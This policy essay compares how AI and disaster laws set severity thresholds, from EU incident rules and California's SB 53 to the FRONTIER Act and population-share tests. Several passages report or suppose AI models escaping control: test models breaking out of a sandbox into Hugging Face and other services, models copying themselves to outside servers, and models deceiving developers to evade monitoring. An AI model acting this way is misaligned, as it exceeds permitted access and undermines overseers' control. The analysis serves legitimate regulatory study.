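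The meaning of "Union market" is also unclear. If it refers only to commerce, a model that damaged privacy or democratic debate without much economic effect might fall outside the definition. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights that EU law builds into it. They admit that the wording isn't conclusive, because the definition seems to require an effect on the market as well as on rights. The drafters could have avoided the problem by leaving out the market.

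### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's incident clause has a much lower threshold. Under European Commission's official text of Article 3, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
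- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, so no one has to add up casualties across incidents. The word "indirectly" loosens the required causal link. If a faulty model shut down a hospital's records system and a patient died because her doctors couldn't see that she was allergic to a drug, the death would probably count.

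The infrastructure item is harder to apply, because the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity for three weeks before engineers restore it. The disruption would be serious, but a company could argue that it was reversible because the power came back. If that argument succeeded, hardly any power cut would qualify under this item, though a death or serious damage during one would still meet another part of the definition.

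The item on rights omits the word "serious", so read literally, it could cover a recruitment system that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her race. A definition in words can set a high threshold in one item and a very low one in the next, and the difference is harder to notice than it would be between two numbers.

The European Commission's Code of Practice applies similar categories to general-purpose models and sets a reporting deadline for each, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. An initial report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of rights. A company must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm.

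The Code's guidance also specifies that harm to health can be "mental and/or physical", which settles the matter for companies that follow the Code. SB 53, by contrast, does not specify whether psychological harm is a "serious injury".

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that businesses widely criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms were vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked companies for examples and comments. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, a final version was to follow the consultation and was expected to apply from 2 August 2026.

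### SB 1047's catch-all

California's vetoed SB 1047 used both words and numbers to define critical harm. The definition listed harms from weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits by itself, then added "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to cover disasters that didn't fit the list.

Suppose a gang uses a model to attack accounting software that thousands of small businesses rely on, causing $3 billion in damage. The bill's cyberattack category covered only critical infrastructure, which might not include accounting software. Under the catch-all, a court could compare the damage with the $500 million threshold in the listed categories and easily find it severe enough. The state would still have to show that the attack harmed "public safety and security", and the developer's lawyers would argue that it harmed only some businesses' finances.

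Tying the words to listed examples is a good compromise because it gives a court something to compare a new harm with. It works best for harms similar in kind to the examples. A judge can compare $3 billion in damage with $500 million but has no obvious way to compare a rigged election with either amount. The bill also left "mass casualties" undefined, so it gave courts a less precise benchmark for deaths than for damage.

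Under SB 1047, a developer that misjudged the catch-all clause could have broken the law just by releasing a product. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so a vague clause would do less harm and be easier to justify, but legislators dropped the catch-all from that bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Global catastrophe and human extinction

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 describes two tiers of far larger harm. The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on both every ten years.

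The tiers are easy to distinguish mainly because extinction has a clear boundary. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would do enormous harm to civilization but leave more than seven billion people alive. It would belong only in the lower tier, which is clear even without an exact definition of "significantly".

An agency could still limit global catastrophic risks to existential ones by deciding that harm to civilization is significant only when it threatens the survival of the species. The words "set back" make this reading hard to defend, since a civilization can be set back only if it survives.

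It is less clear whether the lower tier also includes extinction. The 2022 Senate bill covered events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The enacted definition leaves out "destroy". A strict reader could infer that Congress wanted to keep total destruction out of the lower tier. On that reading, a disaster that ended civilization but left 10,000 survivors would fall into neither tier, because it would not be extinction.

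Destroying civilization is better read as an extreme way of significantly harming it. The rest of the act supports this. The section that requires an assessment mentions only global catastrophic risk, but the report based on that assessment must also cover existential risk. This makes most sense if existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks.

The act also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which blurs the distinction. It covers threats that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilization. The definition does not require the infrastructure failure to be global, so a solar storm that destroyed one country's power grid could be a "global catastrophic and existential threat" without being either a global catastrophic risk or an existential one.

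So far the blurring of the two tiers hasn't mattered much, because the same report covers both and the act doesn't require separate estimates for each. Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has published its first assessment. If Congress had required a report for one tier and a ban for the other, companies would have a reason to dispute the boundary, and the careless combined definition would be a problem.

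Homeland security law also has a term for smaller disasters, "catastrophic incident". As defined in this part of the U.S. Code, it covers heavy casualties or damage, mass evacuations, and disruption that severely affects the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, "national morale" or government functions "in an area". The act doesn't specify how large the area must be. It would be strange to express national morale as a number, but most people would agree that some attacks have damaged it.

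The definition also suggests a way to judge severity without a number. A catastrophic incident may be one that rapidly exceeds the resources of state and local governments and private organisations in the area. Three hundred casualties could overwhelm a rural county with one small hospital, while a big city might manage. The definition's legal effect is that federal agencies must prepare a strategy to meet people's basic needs after such incidents. The vagueness causes few problems because officials can plan for disasters without knowing exactly which ones will qualify.

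### Do words give enough notice?

The main objection to standards that describe severity in words is that a company can't easily comply with a threshold if it can't tell where the threshold is. A recent attempt to check a developer's safety claims shows that this problem occurs in practice.

Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which claimed that one of its models couldn't cause "severe harm" even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a paper by outside reviewers, found that the safety case never formally defined the term. In a separate paper, the company had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It said that a self-driving car crash was too small and that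 human extinction clearly qualified, but it deliberately left society to decide where the threshold lies between them.

That leaves almost every disaster in dispute. To continue their work, the reviewers wrote their own definition after looking at New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks. Their threshold was more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

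Other reviewers could reasonably have chosen different figures. An accident with 80 deaths and little economic damage would not be severe on these figures, but it would exceed New York's threshold of 50. The company's words could also support a far higher threshold. "Significantly harm humanity" is close to Congress's wording for global catastrophic risk, and few people would say that 101 deaths significantly harm a population of eight billion. A company and its reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model is safe only because they define "severe" differently.

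The case is good evidence that words can fail to give notice, but a company's document has no regulator to interpret it. A legislature can write a general standard and have officials explain it as they learn more, as the EU has begun to do. The European Commission's Code names four risks, sets reporting deadlines and clarifies that mental harm counts. Companies that sign it must also define and justify the levels of risk they consider acceptable in a document, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Once the Office has enough of these documents and incident reports, it should be able to see where companies disagree and publish a common answer.

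Officials could also look at what companies report and correct mistakes that legislators would otherwise have to fix. If companies sent in thousands of reports about trivial infringements of rights, officials could explain which infringements to report. They could also explain that "irreversible" includes lasting consequences if nobody reported a three-week power cut because engineers had eventually restored the supply.

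This reply is persuasive only if the guidance arrives in time and companies can rely on it. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission published its draft guidance on serious incidents more than a year later. The Code is voluntary and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Good guidance also requires enough staff. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs of the safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to track developments at the frontier.

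Guidance can also undo some of the benefit of describing severity in words, because officials often clarify a broad phrase by listing examples, and companies then concentrate on the list. The Code reduces this danger by requiring signatories to search for unlisted risks. It also directs them to interpret their commitments in line with the aim of reducing systemic risk, which makes gaps in the wording harder to exploit.

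Legislators could deal with the delay by postponing penalties under a threshold described in words until the regulator has published examples of harms that meet it and harms that don't. Companies would have fair notice before they faced a fine, and the statute could still cover a disaster that none of the examples described.

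## Triggers that require no harm

A threshold based on harm requires somebody to count or predict victims. Some drafters prefer duties that begin with a dangerous event or capability, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### The case for acting early

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model in March, and in November somebody uses them to make a nerve agent that kills 80 people. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A law triggered only by casualties would not apply until November. By then the weights may be on hundreds of machines in a dozen countries, and no court order could recover them. In March, the police might still have caught the thieves, and other developers could have fixed the same security flaw.

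Acting early matters most for harms that nobody can reverse. A regulator can recall a faulty toaster after counting the first few injuries, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. The threat of having to pay compensation also deters companies less when the potential disaster is very large. No AI company could pay for a pandemic, and once the damage exceeds what a company owns, the company pays nothing more for any further damage.

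Dangerous events are also more common than disasters, so officials can learn more from them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes five incidents, disclosed by companies in 2026, in which models being tested got into other organizations' systems. One was at OpenAI, three were at Anthropic and one was at Meta. A regulator told only about deaths would probably have learned nothing from them.

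*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also favors preventing intolerable outcomes over adding safeguards afterward. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are limited, and for setting them with a margin of safety. Suppose a company tests whether its model can guide a novice through the ten steps of making a pathogen, and experts think a model becomes dangerous at eight. The company should set its threshold lower, perhaps at six, because users may get more out of the model than the testers did.

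The same recommendations call for developers to compare a model with a suitable base case. If a novice with a search engine can already complete five steps, a model that helps him complete six adds less than it would if he could complete none without it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies accepted the general idea when they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They can base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of its risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as long as it's possible to assess whether the model has crossed them.

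Acting early will cause false alarms. Most escapes from a test environment will probably be harmless and end with an engineer closing a gap in the network. False alarms, like a harm threshold that is set too low, matter far more if the law bans products than if it only requires reports.

### Critical safety incidents, clause by clause

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the draft federal bill, both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Their lists contain the same four events, but the conditions differ for two of them:

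| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Only if death or bodily injury results | No harm required |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Only if harm results | Only if harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm required |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm required, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm required, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

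California's loss-of-control reporting requirement applies only if someone is injured, though a minor injury is enough. If a model running a laboratory robot stops obeying its operators and the robot breaks a technician's wrist, the developer must report it. If the model instead copies itself to a server abroad and nobody gets hurt, the loss-of-control item doesn't apply, even though most safety officials would rather hear about that incident than the broken wrist.

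The difference also affects when a developer must report. If the developer in the earlier example discovers the theft in March, the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 until someone is hurt in November, so the usual 15-day deadline starts only then. The draft bill in the US House of Representatives gives a developer 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report would be due in March.

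California's narrower list has advantages. An injury is easy to recognize, and the state won't receive hundreds of reports about trivial events. Under the federal draft, an engineer who opened a file of model weights without the right clearance could create a reportable incident, because the item on unauthorized access has no minimum severity.

The federal draft also doesn't define "loss of control". The term clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists attempts to shut it down. It's less clear whether it covers a shopping assistant that keeps issuing refunds after its operator tells it to stop. A developer that wrongly decides an incident isn't covered could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to report it. The bill allows a Commerce Department official to set the format of reports and request extra information, but it doesn't expressly allow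 that official to define "loss of control".

The deception item applies only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Companies test whether their models will lie to them, and having to report every lie they found would give them a reason to test less. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the item still depends on the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. In the federal draft, only the items on weights and loss of control apply regardless of those thresholds.

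If Congress passed the bill, developers might not have to follow both lists. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would override state rules on reporting incidents of this kind, through a clause aimed at laws such as SB 53. At least for reporting, replacing the state rules looks better for public safety, since the federal list is broader and has a shorter deadline.

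### Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and a company's internal use as well as public release, so the Secretary could act before any customer had used the model. No harm needs to have occurred, but the possible harm must still exceed the usual threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

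An order would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond. The Secretary can skip this notice if the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
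4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If a developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A careful developer would therefore wait until the tenth day to request a hearing.

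Courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except for constitutional claims. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model unless the order says otherwise, so a company couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

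The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is broader than it sounds, because only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself can be years away. Suppose a model could help a terrorist group grow a pathogen, but the group would need three years to do it. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend the model immediately, because the risk of those deaths already exists.

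On that reading, almost every catastrophic risk is also imminent, so "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to define a separate term. The bill also lets the Secretary skip notice when the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for it, which suggests that imminence is related to time.

Congress would do better to define a risk as imminent if waiting for ordinary procedures would make the harm much harder to prevent. Requiring that the deaths be likely within, say, 90 days would defeat the purpose of acting early. Once the terrorists have their instructions, suspending the model won't stop them, even if the attack is years away.

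Emergency orders don't depend on the bill's other test, in which outside assessors ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If assessors decide that a model fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides only whether the imminent risk exists. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to consider the model's benefits or to issue an order.

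This could matter for a model that hospitals use to design cancer drugs but that could also help design a toxin. Even if the assessors concluded that the benefits outweigh the risk, the Secretary could suspend the model. But the Secretary can instead restrict particular users or uses, so an order could let the hospitals keep their access and cut off everyone else's.

### Expected harm as a threshold

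A law could also begin to apply when a model's expected harm is high enough, without waiting for an incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes how to estimate expected harm for misuse. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the risk into pathways, such as ransomware attacks on companies by criminal gangs.
2. For each pathway, multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success.
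3. Do this for a world with the AI model and for one without it, subtract, and add up the differences across all pathways.
4. Adjust the result for how the developer releases the model.

To estimate the chance of success, the method breaks an attack into phases. If a gang can get into a network by phishing (tricking an employee) or through a software flaw, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw).

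The gang must then succeed at every later phase, so the method multiplies the chances together.

Here is an example with invented figures. Phishing works 20% of the time and a software flaw 10%, so the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The gang then has a 50% chance of reaching the important files and a 25% chance of locking them before anyone notices. The overall chance of success is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 3.5%. With 10,000 attempts a year and $2 million of damage per success, the expected annual harm without AI is $700 million.

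Now suppose a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the chance of success to 5%. Expected harm rises to $1.5 billion, so the model adds $800 million a year. This figure is for the method's standard case, a model that anyone can use through the developer's own servers. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers, the added harm might be a quarter as large, or $200 million. If it published the weights, which people could copy and strip of safeguards, the added harm might be one and a half times that of the standard case, or $1.2 billion.

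A threshold of $1 billion a year in added harm would therefore apply to the model only if the developer published the weights. This is attractive because the developer could avoid the heavier duties by releasing the model more carefully. The method also adds up all 750 successful attacks in the example, which SB 53's single-incident rule wouldn't allow.

The weakness is that the inputs are uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* relies on an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased this damage by 1%, it would add $5 billion by the central estimate, but the true figure could easily be $1 billion or $10 billion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, and 1% of that is $166 million. A company and a regulator could therefore agree about everything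 the model does and still disagree about whether it crosses a $1 billion threshold.

For biological weapons, the paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to support any number. This is a serious limitation because a pandemic is one of the clearest examples of irreversible harm. The method works best where there are thousands of past attacks to learn from, but in those areas it is usually safe for a law to wait for some evidence of harm.

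For AI systems that do AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. Researchers would measure progress, work out the normal trend, and check whether a new model exceeds it. They would not have to predict what the faster progress will lead to. The argument for this trigger is that faster progress could worsen several other risks at once, including loss of control and the concentration of power.

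AI companies' policies already differ over whether to measure harm or capability. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold from the same year depends on what a model can do, such as automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's, for example if the developer limits access so well that hardly any criminals can use it.

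### Bans on capabilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI above a certain capability level. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but the bill's wording shows how hard such a ban is to draft.

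The sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defined it to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A chatbot that translates, writes code and summarizes contracts as well as most people do might already meet that definition.

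By 23 September, the system had to be one that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is a much higher standard, though it still isn't clear whether the system has to outperform an average person or the best expert in each field. A system could also qualify if it were capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

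The bill would also ban systems that might lead to superintelligence. Del Schlangen writes in the magazine Reason that it defines a "precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. He cites a press release in which the sponsors claim that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Hacking of this kind is also on the list, so the bill would ban today's models if the sponsors are right about what they can do.

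Casar may well see that as the bill's purpose. In the September release, he said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* also reports that he told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves.

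A company wouldn't necessarily have to destroy an existing model. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to modify a system or disconnect it from the internet.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the bill covers existing systems, but it doesn't solve the fair notice problem. The bill sets no minimum for "automate." Engineers have long used software to choose a model's settings, which automates a small part of AI research. Reckless violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison, so people need to know how much automation the bill allows.

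A measure of speed might help determine whether AI is "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's role in the research. Whether a doubling is enough to count as "greatly" is debatable. Congress could settle the question by writing a figure into the bill, though different ways of measuring progress could give different answers.

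The think tank ITIF (2026) objects more broadly that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. A ban does not take a model's benefits into account, while the FRONTIER Act's assessors would have to consider them. The best reply is that weighing benefits against risks requires some idea of the probability of disaster, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a superintelligent system would overthrow its makers. If such a system did escape human control, legislators might not be able to pass another law in response.

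That reply is much stronger for superintelligence than for the precursors. A model that speeds up research can still be shut down, so the law could require a license for it and ban only systems that might be impossible to stop.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had its staff and its rules. The pause would depend on the amount of computation used in training, rather than on harm or capability. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, the figure that the EU AI Act also uses. Developers could tell fairly easily whether the pause applied to them, but it would stop work on harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

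### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. We assume that at least one of them was a frontier model, that the breach injured nobody, and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

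SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report this incident. The models escaped control, but the loss-of-control item requires death or bodily injury. The item on catastrophic risk probably doesn't apply either, unless a court accepts that such a risk can materialize on a much smaller scale than the act describes.

The remaining trigger, deception, requires no injury. OpenAI might have had to report the breach if its models misled the company to get around its monitoring, but probably not if they only found a gap in the network. It's also unclear whether the testing exception would apply, because a test of whether models can hack isn't necessarily designed to see whether they'll deceive their developer. OpenAI would have had to settle these questions before it knew whether it had a legal duty to tell the state that its models had broken into another company.

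The answer would have been much clearer under the FRONTIER Act, had it been in force. Models that leave their test environment and break into outside services are out of control in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. Its lawyers could argue that a developer hasn't lost control while it can still switch the models off, but that would be a poor reading of a clause meant to give early warning, because being able to switch a model off is little help to a company that doesn't yet know what the model is doing.

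An emergency order would be harder to justify. The bill's list of conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control, but the Secretary would also have to find a material risk of harm above the bill's casualty or damage threshold. The breach itself apparently caused far less harm than that. The Secretary could argue that models able to reach five outside services might next reach a hospital network or a payment system.

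OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the test environment, and if the fix removed the imminent risk, the Secretary would have to withdraw the order. A sensible order might therefore allow testing to continue only on computers with no connection to the internet. The bill permits this because it lets an order depend on whether specified safeguards are in place.

The Sanders-Casar bill could have applied before the breach. If the models could get around restrictions to hack into computers, merely possessing them might have been illegal, and the escape would only have been evidence of what they could do.

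California could fix the gap in its law by deleting the injury requirement from the loss-of-control item. It should also define loss of control, perhaps as a model entering a system its developer hasn't authorized it to enter, or continuing to act after its developer has tried to stop it. The Hugging Face breach would meet that definition even if OpenAI could have switched the models off at any time.

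## Thresholds set as a share of a population or system

An attack that seriously injured 51 people in Los Angeles would meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties, but the deaths of all 45 people in a village would not. The village would no longer exist, while Los Angeles would carry on.

Drafters who prefer to set the threshold as a share want it to reflect whether a community can still function and recover. If a town of 500 loses 50 people, it may well lose its only doctor and half its volunteer firefighters, and everyone left will have known some of the dead. The share affected also matters in networks. If 0.1% of a bank's customers can't reach their money, staff can deal with them by phone, but if 30% can't, the others will hear about it and try to withdraw theirs, and the bank may fail even if the original fault was minor.

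A threshold set as a share also scales with the size of the population or system, as in the school closure example, so the same percentage can suit a small bank and a very large one.

A share of the population can't be the only threshold, because it seems to give some lives more weight than others. Under a 10% rule, five deaths in a village of 50 would count, but 5,000 deaths in a city of a million would not. No legislature should accept that result. A share works much better alongside a fixed number of deaths, which covers large losses of life wherever they happen. The share then covers the further harm of a community that can't recover.

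### The 10% convention in research

Researchers on global catastrophes have used shares for decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sets its threshold at about 10% of humanity and counts everyone affected, not only those killed. The 10% figure goes back at least to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), which defined a global catastrophe in terms of deaths, as one that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact" (quoted in ScienceAlert). A few months later, *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same test.

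Whether the 1918 flu counts as a catastrophe depends on whether the threshold is based on deaths or people affected. The flu killed as many as 5% of people, according to a HuffPost article about the 2016 report, which is half of what a 10% death threshold requires. But by common estimates it infected about a third of humanity, so it easily meets a threshold based on people affected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it as an example of a catastrophe.

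A threshold based on how many people are affected also has to specify how severely they are affected. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, separate the scope of a harm from its intensity. Their chart of risks includes global warming of 0.001°C, which would affect everyone on Earth but too slightly for anyone to notice.

Drafters would need a time limit too. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says a forecasting project he worked on defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. A disease that killed 1.5% of humanity every year for a decade would kill about 14% in total, ignoring births, but no more than about 7% in any five years. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the same project, it is doubtful that any event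 in recorded history clearly qualifies. The HuffPost article estimates that the Black Death may have killed nearly one in six people, which is more than 10%, but the time limit could still exclude it.

Bostrom and Cirkovic use absolute figures instead. They don't count a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage as a global catastrophe, but they do count one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Even the lower death toll is 200 times SB 53's casualty threshold. The higher one is only about 0.12% of humanity, so a pandemic could kill eighty times as many people and still fall short of 10% of the population. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also uses an absolute figure, giving "several million fatalities" as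 an example of catastrophic harm.

Absolute figures become less useful when the population changes a lot. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples of disasters with more than 10 million deaths include the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China. The world probably had fewer than 300 million people then, so 10 million deaths were more than 3% of humanity. The same share today would be over 270 million people.

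In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) regard all these thresholds as arbitrary, including a 1999 definition that required the death of a quarter of humanity. They prefer to ask whether an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. They also reject the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be vastly worse than the death of 99% of people. They say he assumed that the surviving 1% would soon rebuild, but the survivors might never do so.

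If recovery is what matters, a 10% threshold measures it only roughly. An attack that killed a few hundred people could do lasting damage to a country if they were the engineers who knew how to restart its power grid. But a court can determine whether harm has reached 10% far more easily than whether a society can no longer recover, and the argument for defining the legal threshold as a share depends on that practical advantage.

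Some researchers set the threshold as a share of humanity without giving a number. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization, notes that people who work on existential risk often reserve "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill "a substantial fraction" of humanity without causing extinction.

### Shares and extents already in force

Financial regulators in the EU already use shares to decide which computer incidents are serious. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident at a financial firm meets the threshold for clients and transactions if it affects any of the following:

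- more than 10% of all clients using the affected service;
- more than 100,000 clients using that service;
- more than 30% of the financial counterparts (the firms it deals with) whose activities relate to the service;
- more than 10% of the service's daily average transactions, by number or by value;
- a client or counterpart that matters enough to the firm's business or to the market.

The recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, give a reason for using both a share and a fixed number. The thresholds should suit firms of every size without burdening small ones unfairly, but an incident at a large firm can affect many clients and still fall below the share. The recitals don't explain why the figure is 10% for clients and 30% for counterparts. One possible reason is that firms have far fewer counterparts than clients. At a firm with eight counterparts, an incident affecting just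 one of them would exceed a 10% threshold.

The last item on the list is a different kind of test, since a single client can be significant because of what depends on it. A problem at one clearing house, which settles trades for many banks, could matter more than a problem for 10,000 savers.

Only "major" incidents must be reported. To be major, an incident that meets this threshold must also affect critical services and normally meet at least one other threshold. If a three-hour outage in a critical service affects 500 of a bank's 4,000 clients, the incident is major because it passes the client test, at 12.5%, and the separate test for downtime of more than two hours. At a bank with 4 million clients, 500 would be only 0.0125%, which fails the client test. The larger bank might still have to report the outage if journalists covered it, because media coverage is another threshold. Because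 there are several tests, less depends on whether 10% is exactly the right figure.

EU rules on chemical accidents measure the damaged part directly, without working out a fraction. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is known as Seveso III, after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated in 1976. Annex VI, as adopted in 2012, lists the accidents that member states must report to the Commission. The environmental thresholds are:

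| What the accident damages | Minimum extent |
|---|---|
| Land habitat protected by legislation | 0.5 hectares |
| More widespread habitat, including farmland | 10 hectares |
| River or canal | 10 kilometers |
| Lake or pond | 1 hectare |
| Delta | 2 hectares |
| Coastline or open sea | 2 hectares |
| Aquifer or underground water | 1 hectare |

Damage to land must be permanent or long-term, and damage to rivers, lakes or the sea must be significant or long-term. Nobody has to show that the whole river is in danger or establish its total length. The clauses on damage to a part therefore have an effect of their own.

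Measuring by extent has the disadvantage of ignoring the size of the whole pond or lake. Under the annex, one hectare counts the same whether it is half of a two-hectare pond or 0.002% of a 50,000-hectare lake. The annex does account for rarity, since half a hectare of protected land counts as much as ten hectares of ordinary farmland.

An accident also qualifies under the directive if it interrupts drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone services for more than two hours and the number of people affected multiplied by the number of hours is at least 1,000. For example, a power cut that affects 400 people for two and a half hours meets this threshold exactly.

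The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, uses the same kind of arithmetic with a much higher threshold. Its *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) generally requires a provider to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 "user-minutes". An outage that affects 30,000 people for 30 minutes meets both conditions. The current rule, *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, keeps the 900,000 figure for cable companies' telephone service.

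This is an absolute amount, and it works badly for small places. If a town of 500 people lost all its phones, the outage would take 30 hours to reach 900,000 user-minutes. If a chemical accident in Europe cut off the phones in a town of the same size, the outage would pass the Seveso figure in just over two hours. Staff at the Kansas regulator proposed lowering the American threshold to 150,000 user-minutes to capture rural outages, and the town would then have reached it in five hours.

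The FCC refused, even though it agreed that phone service is especially vital in remote areas where emergency help is far away. It said its threshold could lead to more rural reports if rural networks proved less reliable. This is a weak answer, because an outage in a town of 500 would still have to last more than a day before it had to be reported. A better defense is that the FCC wanted a manageable number of reports. It expected only a few more than the roughly 200 a year it already received, and a rule based on 10% of each town's users would probably have produced many more.

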